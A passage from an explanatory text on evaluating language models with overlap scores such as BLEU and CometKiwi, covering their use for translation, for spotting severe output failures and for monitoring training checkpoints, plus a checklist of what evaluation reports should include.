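Overlap scores remain useful when the prompt largely determines the wording of a good answer, as in translation or copying a clause from a contract. Even for translation, better options exist. Kocmi and colleagues found that BLEU agreed with people on 70.3% of all the system pairs in their study, while CometKiwi, a neural network that rates translations without a reference translation, agreed on 81.5%. They recommend using CometKiwi together with a second score of a different type.

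Overlap scores can also help detect severe failures. If a tuned model starts to answer every request with a single letter, in the wrong language or not at all, BLEU against almost any sensible reference drops close to zero. A developer can compute BLEU for thousands of answers within minutes. Computing it in the safety study could have exposed the one-letter replies before anyone ran a safety classifier on them.

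The third use is to monitor a model during training. A developer who saves a checkpoint every few hundred steps can't pay people to compare each one with the starting model, but can compute BLEU for all of them on a fixed set of prompts. If the score falls suddenly between two checkpoints, the developer can run the full check on those two. The full check is still needed at the end of training, even if the score stays steady.

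### What to report

Readers can only judge a result that uses overlap scores if they know how the researchers got it. A report should include:

- **The references:** who or what wrote them, how many there are for each prompt, and whether the same source supplied the training examples.
- **The scores:** the line of settings that SacreBLEU prints or the equivalent code from BERTScore, and whether the BERTScores are raw or rescaled.
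- **Answer lengths:** the typical length of the references and of each model's answers, since a change in length alone can move BLEU by 40% in either direction.
- **The comparison:** the prompts, decoding settings and number of training runs, and for each ability the budget, the items lost and gained, and the interval.
- **The judge:** which model or people compared the answers, with what instructions, in which order, and how often an LLM judge agreed with people on a sample.
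- **The raw outputs:** every answer from both models, so that others can score them again with better methods and find failures that the first set of scores missed.
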